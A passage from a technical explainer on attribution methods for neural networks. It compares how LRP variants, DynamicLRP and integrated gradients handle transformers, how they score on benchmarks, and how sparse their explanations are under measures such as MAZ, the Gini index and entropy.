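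The games also lead to new rules. A lower temperature concentrates relevance on the strongest routes, while a higher one spreads it over more inputs, so a user can partly control how sparse the explanation is. Another variant makes the players avoid neurons whose values vary strongly when the input is noisy. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, one of the new variants located objects better than every other method in the paper's own comparison.

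The game makes it easier to see what the existing rules have in common. It isn't independent evidence that they are right, because the paper says the two games were chosen to reproduce them. The user still has to choose α, β and ε, and now the temperature as well.

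## Applying the three methods to transformers

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights that don't depend on the input. A transformer also multiplies together quantities that it has computed from the input, which causes different problems for the methods.

### How a transformer works

A transformer starts with an embedding of each token, which is a list of numbers, and updates these lists in a series of layers. In BERT-base, an older language network used in several of the tests below, each list has 768 numbers. In image transformers, the tokens are small square patches of the picture.

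In each layer, attention passes information between tokens. The layer computes three shorter lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of token j by the key of token i, entry by entry, and adds up and rescales the products to get a score z_ji. The softmax turns the scores for token j into attention weights A_ji, which are positive and add up to 1. The output for token j is the weighted sum of the values:

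o_j = Σ A_ji · v_i

A layer has several attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different weights. A small network of ordinary neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately.

Layer normalisation keeps a token's numbers in a stable range by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Llama, a family of open language models from Meta, uses a simpler version that only divides by the root mean square.

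### Why the methods need changes

LRP-0, the basic LRP rule, equals gradient × input in ReLU networks, but in a transformer gradient × input no longer conserves relevance. For a product y = a·b, it assigns a·b to a and another a·b to b, so the total is twice the output. Attention contains two such products, one between queries and keys and one between attention weights and values.

Normalisation causes a different error. Suppose a token consists of the numbers 1 and 7. Their root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so normalisation turns them into 0.2 and 1.4. For the output 1.4, gradient × input gives −0.028 to the first number and 0.028 to the second. The total is zero for every input, because scaling all the numbers by the same factor does not change the normalised output.

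Integrated gradients still satisfy completeness, but they need a baseline, and no token means "nothing" the way a black pixel does. Plain gradients are noisy in transformers too. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found very noisy heatmaps for plain gradients and gradient × input on a Llama model with 1 billion weights.

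### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

Ali and colleagues (2022) restored conservation by treating some computed quantities as constants in the backward pass. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the method has two rules:

- The attention weights count as fixed weights, so all the relevance of an attention output goes to the values.
- The divisor in the normalisation counts as a constant, so the layer becomes a weighted sum. In the example above, the number 7 then gets the full 1.4.

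This version is called CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation. Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 1.1 and 0, which give attention weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 2 and −2. The output is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. CP-LRP assigns a relevance of 1.5 to the first value and −0.5 to the second, which add up to the output.

However, CP-LRP can't explain why the first token has three times the weight of the second. A token that affects the output only by directing attention to other tokens gets no relevance from this layer.

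### Sending relevance through the attention weights

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also explains the attention weights. It takes three steps, shown here for the same example:

1. In the product of attention weights and values, each factor gets half of the relevance. The two values get 0.75 and −0.25, and so do the two weights.
2. The softmax rule passes the relevance of the weights to the scores. Score z_i gets z_i · (R_i − A_i · Σ R_k), where R_i is the relevance of weight A_i. The first score gets 1.1 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5), or about 0.41. The second gets 0 because the score itself is 0.
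3. In the product of queries and keys, each factor again gets half, so the query and the first token's key get about 0.21 each.

The total is now 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.91 instead of 1. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance. They compare the missing relevance to the share assigned to a bias, since the softmax produces positive weights even when all scores are zero.

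Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors has another weakness. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with the function x1·x2·x3 at the input (2, 3, 4). The output is 24 however we group the factors, but the relevances depend on the grouping. The paper gives the values for halving and for leaving one factor out, and the other two rows follow from the formulas.

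| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, grouped as (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Halving, grouped as x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Change in output when one factor is set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance. You et al. confirmed this with a small attention network for handwritten digits. They removed the softmax so that the product of queries, keys and values could be grouped either way without changing the output. AttnLRP's relevances for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of integrated gradients were identical. An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping, and the experiment does not show how much the problem matters there.

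### LRP as a modified gradient

Early LRP toolboxes replaced the backward calculation of every layer. Arras and colleagues prove that it is enough to rewrite a few parts of the network. The rewritten parts produce the same outputs, but the software treats some quantities in them as constants when it computes gradients. Multiplying the resulting gradient by the input then gives the LRP relevances. In the table, const(…) marks these constants.

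| Part | Original formula | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value, CP-LRP | A·v | const(A)·v |
| Any product, AttnLRP | a·b | ½·a·b + const(½·a·b) |
| Normalisation, where s is the divisor | (x − average)/s | (x − average)/const(s) |
| Nonlinear function | g(z) | z·const(g(z)/z) |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | softmax(z) | no change |

For the AttnLRP product a·b, let G be the derivative of the explained output with respect to the product. The product's relevance is then a·b·G. The replacement has the same value as the product, but its derivative with respect to a is ½·b instead of b. Gradient × input therefore assigns half of the product's relevance, ½·a·b·G, to a and the other half to b.

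The replacement for nonlinear functions uses the ratio g(z)/z, which caused very large relevances for the sigmoid and softplus. Transformers mostly use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth functions that equal zero at z = 0, and their ratios stay between 0 and 1. The calculation also never divides by a small sum, so it needs no ε.

This implementation of AttnLRP was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as the method's original toolbox on BERT-base, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on the smaller Llama model. But someone still has to find and rewrite the right parts of each new network.

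### What DynamicLRP automates

DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias (2025) present in *Always Keep Your Promises*, applies an LRP rule to each elementary operation in the forward pass, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication. It works backwards through the record of these operations that software keeps for computing gradients. New model designs mostly combine the same operations in new ways, so they rarely need new rules.

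The record lacks some of the numbers LRP needs. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the software stores neither a nor b, but LRP needs both values to divide the relevance of c between them. In such cases, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backwards until it reaches operations that did store their results. It uses these results to recalculate a and b, divides the relevance, and passes the shares along the route it has already covered.

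DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operation types and could handle 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks for text, images and sound. But it does not decide which LRP rules are appropriate. When Lee and Millan Arias ran their test on an image transformer, they used the γ rule with γ = 130 for convolutional layers and 0.001 for linear layers, and skipped the softmax.

### Baselines and scores for tokens

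With the usual baseline for text, an embedding of zeros, the points on the path of integrated gradients are scaled-down embeddings that match no real token. The method gives a relevance to every number in an embedding, and the user adds these up to get one score per token:

r_t = Σ (x_td − x′_td) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_td dα

where the sum runs over all positions d in the embedding of token t. The token scores keep the same total, but positive and negative parts can cancel. A token whose embedding has one number with a relevance of 0.9 and another with −0.7 gets only 0.2.

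Plain gradients have no such total to preserve. Arras and colleagues tried adding up either the absolute values or the squares of a token's gradients and reported the better result. With either choice, a word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, which is not true of the square root of the sum of squares.

A second prompt can serve as a more meaningful baseline. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) uses pairs of prompts with different correct next tokens and computes integrated gradients along the line from one prompt to the other. The relevances explain why the network's preference between the two tokens differs between the prompts. This suits controlled experiments, but a spam filter's operator would have to write a matching legitimate email for every message.

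### Integrated gradients inside a layer

Users may also want to know how information moves between tokens within the network. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies integrated gradients separately to the attention and the MLP of each layer. Integrated gradients require a single number as output, but a layer produces a list of numbers for each token. LIG therefore explains the distance between this list and the one the baseline produces.

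Suzuki and colleagues rescale the relevances into shares that add up to 1. To get a token's share in the whole layer, they multiply its share in each attention head by the head's share in the output of the MLP part, and add up the products. For example, if a token has shares of 0.4 and 0.1 in a layer's two heads, and the heads have shares of 0.7 and 0.3 in the output, the token's share in the layer is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.31.

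Suzuki and colleagues used BERT-base and 1,700 sentences to test whether these combined shares match those from integrated gradients applied to the whole layer. The match was closest when the attention and the whole layer both used the target token's own numbers as the baseline for every token, with an average distance of 0.214 between the two sets of shares. With zeros as the baseline for the whole layer, the best combination had a distance of 0.769, although they warn against comparing distances between different whole-layer baselines. The baseline for the MLP made little difference.

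The target token always gets a relevance of zero because its own numbers are the baseline. The relevances therefore explain only what the other tokens add, and the target's share needs a separate estimate. The test compares integrated gradients only with themselves, so a close match shows that the shares are consistent but not that they are correct. The method needs many calculations for each layer and head, so Suzuki and colleagues tested only BERT-base.

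### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested LRP and gradients on about 28,500 sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence, at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They applied both methods to the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, using only sentences where the network preferred the correct form. A parser marked the subject. The table shows the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance.

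| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
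| Random relevances | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP did best on both Llama models and on BERT-large, and tied with the plain gradient on BERT-base. ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2. It also divides the logit among the tokens, but it does not trace relevance back through the MLPs. CP-LRP beat AttnLRP on GPT-2 but did worse than it on the other networks. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences, since the networks consist of similar parts. The best method for one family of models may therefore not be the best for another.

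The performance of plain gradients ranged from tied for first on BERT-base to almost random on Llama. Gradient × input did no better than random scores on GPT-2 small, so the LRP corrections for products and normalisation matter. Even so, AttnLRP assigned only 38.7% of the positive relevance to the subject on the smaller Llama model, compared with 12.7% for random scores. The rest went to other words, some of which may have helped the network.

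The benchmark depends on marking the correct subject for each verb. An earlier study marked the first subject in each sentence, which sometimes belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small, which is higher when the subject ranks near the top, was about 0.60 in that study and 0.81 with the corrected subjects.

Arras and colleagues did not test integrated gradients. They argue that users cannot choose a baseline without knowing the right answer, and that the method needs many more passes through the network.

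### Comparing relevance with leaving one token out

A study by You and colleagues included integrated gradients. They used BERT-base networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative, with single sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB. They hid each token from the network in turn and recorded how far the logit fell, then measured the correlation between these changes and the tokens' relevance scores.

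They also deleted tokens in order of relevance. The gap in the table is the network's average output when they deleted the least relevant tokens first minus its average output when they deleted the most relevant first, so a larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one token out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
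| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agrees better than AttnLRP with the effect of leaving one token out, especially on SST. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the gradient at the actual scores. When the scores are large but similar, this gradient may poorly predict the effect of removing a token. Treating the attention weights as constants in only the last six of the 12 layers raised the correlation on SST to 0.55, slightly higher than when this was done in all layers.

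But leave-one-out scores are not a reliable standard for accuracy, because they miss repeated evidence, such as the two trigger words in the spam example. Long reviews probably contain similar repetition. On IMDB, both LRP versions produced more than twice the gap of the leave-one-out scores, so they were better at ranking tokens for deletion in groups. CP-LRP's higher correlation with the leave-one-out scores therefore does not show that it is more accurate than AttnLRP. The gap was larger for AttnLRP on SST and for CP-LRP on IMDB.

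Integrated gradients did badly on both measures. On IMDB, deleting their top tokens first did less damage than deleting their bottom tokens first.

### Tests on pictures and internal components

Lee and Millan Arias ran a similar deletion test on the image transformer ViT-B/16 with 1,000 pictures. They replaced four patches at a time with blurred ones and measured the area between the two deletion curves.

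| Method | Area between curves | Explanations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | not measured | over 12 GB |
| Gradient × input | −0.003 | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| Random relevances | −0.023 | – | – |

The two LRP implementations performed far better than the other methods. Gradient × input was fast but hardly better than random, and integrated gradients needed more memory than the graphics card had. Averaged gradients can do well in a network without attention, since SmoothGrad reached 1.50 on VGG16, compared with 1.77 for DynamicLRP. The paper gives two different names for the image dataset in the ViT test, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

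Integrated gradients did better in experiments where Arora and colleagues ranked a network's internal components instead of its input tokens. They kept the top-ranked components, replaced the values of all others with those from the paired prompt, and checked whether the network still scored the original answer above the alternative. The networks ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Their own method, which learns a ranking by training, did best on average across the different numbers of components kept. On a measure that gives higher scores for finding a small set of sufficient components, integrated gradients came close to that method and did better for some types of component.

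AttnLRP's ranking was similar to the learned method's. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from it mainly on the MLPs, not the attention heads. The paired prompts may explain why integrated gradients did so much better here than on film reviews, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) provides more indirect evidence for AttnLRP. Allouche and Keshet studied language models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes describe objects that are not there. They added up the relevance of all picture tokens and adjusted the keys and values during each answer to increase this total, while keeping the output close to the original. On yes/no questions about objects in pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The relevances therefore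 seem to contain useful information about how much the model relies on the picture, though the gain does not prove that any single token's score is right.

### Cost in passes

CP-LRP and AttnLRP each need one forward and one backward pass, the same as a plain gradient. Integrated gradients need both passes for every step, and leaving out one token at a time needs a forward pass for each token, plus one for the full text.

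For short texts, measuring each token's effect directly by leaving out one token at a time can take less computation than integrated gradients. For a sentence of 30 tokens, this takes 31 forward passes, while integrated gradients with 300 steps take 300 forward and 300 backward passes. For a review of 500 tokens, integrated gradients with 50 steps would take less computation.

LRP is the better first choice for scoring a transformer's input tokens, because it did much better than integrated gradients in both deletion tests and needs far less computation. Neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP consistently performs better than the other, but running both takes only two backward passes. Tokens that rank high in only one of them are good candidates for a direct deletion test.

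## Measuring how sparse and concise an explanation is

Warnecke and colleagues point out that an analyst reading the relevances from an attribution method can look at a whole image at once but cannot examine a large set of other features, such as the half a million instructions in a big Android app. For security software, they therefore judge explanations by sparsity as well as accuracy. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) also prefers explanations with few features, but only assumes that longer ones are hard to understand.

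An explanation is sparse if most features have relevance near zero, and concise if a person has only a few features to read. It can be sparse without being concise. If 1% of an app's 500,000 instructions are relevant, the explanation is 99% sparse, but the analyst still has 5,000 instructions to read.

A short explanation can also be wrong. For the example email, an explanation that gave all the relevance to the missing signature would be as sparse as possible but not show why the filter marked the email as spam. Warnecke and colleagues stress that sparsity and accuracy are not correlated and that a useful explanation needs both.

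### Mass around zero

Warnecke and colleagues measure sparsity by the mass around zero (MAZ). They scale the relevances to the range from −1 to 1 and calculate the share of features that lie within a distance r of zero:

MAZ(r) = share of features with |s_i| ≤ r

where s_i is the scaled relevance of feature i. As r grows from 0 to 1, this share rises to 1. A sparse explanation has a curve that rises steeply near r = 0 and then stays almost flat.

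The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and a higher number means a sparser explanation. If we scale the relevances by dividing them by the largest absolute value, the area has a simple formula. A feature adds nothing to the curve until r reaches |s_i|, and from there to r = 1 it adds 1/d, where d is the number of features. It therefore adds (1 − |s_i|)/d to the area, and the sum over all features is

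area = 1 − (1/d) · Σ |s_i|

The area is 1 minus the average absolute value of the scaled relevances. For the example email, LRP with a very small ε gives (0, 0, 2, 1, −1, 0). Dividing by 2 gives (0, 0, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 0). The average absolute value is 1/3, so the area is 0.67.

The scaling matters because the definition only requires a range from −1 to 1. If we instead stretched the LRP relevances so that the lowest became −1 and the highest became 1, the three zeros would move to −1/3 and no longer count as zero.

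Because the relevances are divided by the largest value, one extreme relevance can also make an explanation look sparse. Suppose 999 features have a relevance of 1 and one has a relevance of 100. The scaled relevances are then 0.01 and 1, and the area is 0.99, even though the 999 features account for 91% of the total relevance, in equal shares.

### The Gini index and entropy

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested 15 measures against six criteria. Four of the criteria come from research on the distribution of wealth. In terms of relevance, the criteria are:

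- Robin Hood: moving relevance from a feature with more to a feature with less lowers sparsity, provided that their order does not reverse.
- Scaling: multiplying every relevance by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Rising tide: adding the same amount to every absolute relevance lowers sparsity, unless all are already equal.
- Cloning: adding an exact copy of the whole list changes nothing.
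- Bill Gates: once one relevance is large enough, increasing it further raises sparsity.
- Babies: adding features with zero relevance raises sparsity.

Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, met all six. To calculate it, we sort the absolute relevances from smallest to largest, c_1 to c_d, and call their sum C:

Gini = 1 − 2 · Σ (c_k / C) · (d − k + ½) / d

The Gini index is 0 when all features have equal relevance. When one of d features has all the relevance, the index is 1 − 1/d, or 0.83 for six features. In the example with 1,000 features, the Gini index is 0.09, although the MAZ area is 0.99.

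Hurley and Rickard object to counting zeros because a count treats a tiny value like a large one, which makes it useless for noisy data. Counting the values below a threshold avoids this, but the result then depends on the threshold. The MAZ area, which was not among their 15 measures, needs no threshold but fails the Robin Hood criterion. The relevances (4, 2, 2, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) both have an area of 0.5, although the second list has only two nonzero values. Their Gini values are 0.375 and 0.5, respectively.

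Entropy is another common measure. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) first calculates each feature's share of the total absolute relevance and then the entropy of these shares:

P_i = |r_i| / Σ |r_k|

H = −Σ P_i · ln P_i

Entropy measures complexity, so a lower value means a simpler explanation. It is 0 when one feature has all the relevance and ln d when all d features have the same absolute relevance. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it gives the number of equally relevant features that would have the same entropy. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy, though convenient to compute, may not match what people find complex.

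Adding features with zero relevance does not change the entropy. This violates the Babies criterion, which requires added zeros to increase sparsity, but it suits a measure of conciseness because the extra zeros give the analyst nothing more to read.

The table applies the three measures to the example email, with the all-zero baseline for integrated gradients.

| | Plain gradient | LRP, ε near zero | Integrated gradients |
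|---|---|---|---|
| Relevances | (0, 0, 2, 1, −1, −3) | (0, 0, 2, 1, −1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 1/3, −1, 0) |
| MAZ area | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Gini index | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.54 |
| Equally relevant features with the same entropy | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

All three measures rank LRP as the sparsest and integrated gradients as the least sparse. Integrated gradients come last because they give relevance to both trigger words, although one word would have been enough. If those two words had no relevance, the area would be 0.67, the same as for LRP. But deleting both words lowers the score by one point, so the longer list includes a real effect that the shorter ones omit.

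A user can shorten the list by treating related features as one. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, sums the relevances within each group of features before measuring complexity. If we combine the two trigger words into one feature with a relevance of 1, the entropy for integrated gradients falls from 1.54 to 1.31 and the Gini index rises from 0.33 to 0.36. The MAZ area falls from 0.50 to 0.40, which wrongly suggests that the explanation has become harder to read.

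### Six methods on four security classifiers

Warnecke and colleagues compared the sparsity of six attribution methods on four classifiers. They rebuilt all four from earlier publications and trained them on the original data.

| Classifier | Task | Input | Network | Training and test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Thousands of properties, such as permissions and network addresses | Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
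| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 yes/no properties of the document | Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 10,000 files | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | The app's instructions, up to about half a million | Convolutional network with six layers | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Security flaws in C and C++ code | 50 tokens of code | Recurrent network with 300 LSTM cells | 39,757 code snippets | 90.8% |

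A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and keeps a memory of earlier tokens. LSTM cells are a common way to build this memory.

The white-box methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP with the ε rule. Warnecke and colleagues set ε to 0.001 and used 64 steps for integrated gradients, or 256 for VulDeePecker because its embeddings have many dimensions. The black-box methods were LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which was designed for security software and fits a mixture of linear models. LIME and LEMNA each used 500 altered copies of the input. The table gives the areas under the MAZ curves.

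| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.949 | 0.816 | 0.867 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.886 |
| LRP | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.964 | 0.827 | 0.873 |
| LIME | 0.757 | 0.752 | 0.833 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| SHAP | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| LEMNA | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.625 | 0.416 | 0.612 |

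The white-box methods had the larger areas on every classifier, although SHAP came within 0.003 of plain gradients on VulDeePecker. LEMNA gave high relevance to many tokens there. Warnecke and colleagues attribute this to LEMNA's design, which includes a constraint that pulls the relevances of neighbouring features together.

Integrated gradients had the largest area on all four classifiers, unlike in the spam example, but their lead was substantial only on DAMD. Their area there was 0.999, which means they gave almost every instruction a relevance near zero. A single extreme relevance could produce such an area, but integrated gradients also did well on DAMD when Warnecke and colleagues tested accuracy by removing the top-ranked instructions.

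The number of features with a scaled relevance above 0.2 describes an analyst's work much better than the area does. For an app with 500,000 instructions, LRP's area of 0.964 would allow up to 90,000 relevances above 0.2. For one malicious app from the GoldDream family, LRP left only 14 features above 0.2, few enough to check by hand, whereas LEMNA left 2,048.

*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) applies the same criteria to classifiers that detect network attacks. It compares LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on three datasets of network traffic, and measures sparsity by the number of features whose relevance is below a threshold. If eight of ten features have relevances near zero, an analyst can concentrate on the other two. The paper's summary lists robustness and the ability to explain every input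 as strengths of the white-box methods, but does not mention sparsity.

### Run times

Warnecke and colleagues also measured how long each explanation took on an ordinary server processor. The times are in milliseconds per input.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.1 | 0.0078 | 11 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 110 | 0.054 | 690 | 400 |
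| LRP | 8.4 | 0.0017 | 13 | 29 |
| LIME | 31 | 28 | 740 | 30 |
| SHAP | 9,100 | 430 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| LEMNA | 4,600 | 2,600 | 690,000 | 6,100 |

On DAMD, integrated gradients took 63 times as long as the plain gradient, which roughly matches the 64 steps in its calculation. The ratio was much smaller on Drebin+ and Mimicus+, probably because the software can process many small inputs at once. A graphics processor cut the time for integrated gradients to 15 milliseconds on Drebin+ and 300 milliseconds on DAMD.

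LIME's measured times are shorter than those of integrated gradients on Drebin+ and VulDeePecker, but the times for black-box methods such as LIME exclude creating and classifying the altered copies of the input. LEMNA took about an hour for the largest app.

The paper's summary of these results contains two errors. It lists LRP's average time as 50 milliseconds, although the mean of the four times above is about 13 milliseconds. It also lists both integrated gradients and LRP as taking less than 50 milliseconds, but integrated gradients averaged 300 milliseconds on the same processor.

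### Why the white-box methods nearly tie

On Drebin+ and Mimicus+, plain gradients and LRP have the same area to three decimal places. LRP with a very small ε gives the same relevances as gradient × input in a ReLU network, but this alone does not explain why it matches the plain gradient. In the spam example, the areas for LRP and the plain gradient differ because only the plain gradient gives the missing signature any relevance.

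The tie would make sense if Warnecke and colleagues counted only the properties that each file has. Such a property has the value 1, so multiplying its gradient by its value leaves the gradient unchanged. For the five properties of the example email, the plain gradient and LRP both give (0, 0, 2, 1, −1), so both areas are 0.60.

The size of the areas on Drebin+ supports this explanation. LRP gives zero to absent properties, so an area of 0.846 requires at least 15.4% of the counted properties to be present. That would be a lot for one app if the count included every permission, function and network address that any app might have. This is an inference from the published numbers, and it assumes that both networks use only ReLUs.

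The close result for integrated gradients on Drebin+ and Mimicus+ needs another explanation, which may be that the networks are almost linear between the baseline and a typical file. In the spam example, neurons switch on or off between the baseline and the email, so the area for integrated gradients over the five properties is 0.40 instead of 0.60. Equal areas alone would not show that a network is almost linear, since different lists can have the same area. But Warnecke and colleagues also compared the ten highest-ranked features of each method and report that this comparison agrees with the similar sparsity of the white-box methods.

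The differences are larger on DAMD and VulDeePecker, where the networks turn each instruction or token into an embedding. Embedding values are not all 1, so multiplying by them changes the relevances. VulDeePecker's LSTM cells also use functions other than the ReLU, for which LRP generally doesn't equal gradient × input.

### Sparsity in images

Integrated gradients were the sparsest method on the security classifiers, but on photographs they produced detailed maps in which many pixels had positive or negative relevance. Samek and colleagues found that LRP gave fewer negative values and marked whole parts of an object instead of single pixels. They used the size of the compressed heatmap file to measure how much information a person has to take in, and the table gives the average in bytes.

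| Network | Occlusion | LRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 698 | 1,828 | 5,795 |
| ResNet-50 | 694 | 2,928 | 5,978 |

Samek and colleagues call the maps from integrated gradients overwhelming because every pixel contains information. Occlusion gives the simplest maps by the same measure, but they show only roughly which region matters.

File size measures something different from the MAZ area because JPEG compresses smooth regions well, so a large, even patch can take fewer bytes than a few scattered pixels. This favours occlusion, because Samek and colleagues covered squares of 32 × 32 pixels at a time.

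Samek and colleagues also used different settings from the security study. They combined several LRP rules, including the γ rule, which favours positive contributions, and averaged integrated gradients over five random starting points with only five steps each. The use of photographs may therefore not be the only reason the order of the methods reversed.

### Training a network to give shorter explanations

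The length of an explanation also depends on the network. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Adversarial training alters each training example to increase the network's error as much as possible, changing no feature by more than a small amount δ, and then trains the network on the altered example.

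Chalasani and colleagues explain the effect for a network with a single layer, where each feature x_i has one weight w_i. The label y is 1 or −1, and the ordinary loss is g(−y·Σ w_i·x_i), where g never decreases. The most harmful change moves each feature by δ in the direction that works against the correct label, so the loss becomes

g(δ · Σ |w_i| − y · Σ w_i·x_i)

The new term penalises large weights. Let a be the average of y·x_i, which measures how strongly feature i is associated with the label. Suppose the feature has a positive weight and is independent of the other features once the label is known. The average training step for that weight is then at most proportional to a − δ. With δ = 0.1, training pushes the weight towards zero if a is 0.05, but can increase it if a is 0.4.

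Smaller weights lead directly to smaller relevances. In a network with one layer, integrated gradients equal

r_i = [f(x) − f(x′)] · w_i·(x_i − x′_i) / Σ w_k·(x_k − x′_k)

A feature with a weight of zero has no relevance.

Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weights to the loss. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients and lowered accuracy on unaltered test data, relative to ordinary training.

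| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy loss | Gini gain, L1 regularisation | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (email) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

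On the three image datasets, adversarial training made explanations much sparser than L1 regularisation did. The theory covers only one-layer networks, so it does not explain this result for deep networks. On Mushroom and Spambase, where the networks had one layer, the two techniques increased sparseness by almost the same amount. L1 regularisation would be the better choice for a simple spam filter because it reduced accuracy less.

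Most of the gains are modest. In the spam example, the Gini indices of the plain gradient and LRP differ by 0.08. The 4.7% loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is considerable, although Chalasani and colleagues describe the loss as small. Their approach also replaces the network, so it can't shorten the explanation of a decision an existing classifier has already made.

### Methods with a built-in limit

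Some methods keep the network and limit the explanation instead. Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *SSplain*, developed one for a network that grades an eye disease of premature babies from pictures of the blood vessels in the retina. SSplain searches for a mask M, which multiplies each pixel of the picture X by a number between 0 and 1. It minimises

loss(f(X ⊙ M), y) + λ · Σ |differences between neighbouring values of M|

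where y is the correct grade. At most a fixed number of mask values may be above zero. The first term favours masks that preserve the information the network needs, and the second favours connected areas over scattered pixels.

SSplain computes its mask in 50 rounds. In each round, it adjusts the mask by gradient descent, then makes one copy that keeps only the permitted number of largest values and another with all values between 0 and 1. The next round pulls the mask towards both copies. Because it uses gradient descent, SSplain needs access to the network's gradients, although Sunger and colleagues call it a black-box explainer.

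On 100 test pictures, SSplain did better than nine other methods, including plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, in tests that added or deleted the top-ranked pixels. Its pixels also formed longer connected stretches of blood vessel. On Fashion-MNIST, gradient × input and occlusion did better than SSplain in the deletion test.

In the main experiment, SSplain could keep up to half of the vessel pixels, which is still a lot to inspect. The published pictures show only the top 5% of pixels for every method. A sparse explanation from SSplain is not evidence that the network relies on few pixels, because the user sets the maximum in advance. Even if the network used all the vessel pixels about equally, SSplain would have to leave out half of them.

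The temperature in the routing game from *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also affects how sparse an explanation is, but it does not set the number of features.

### Shortening a list

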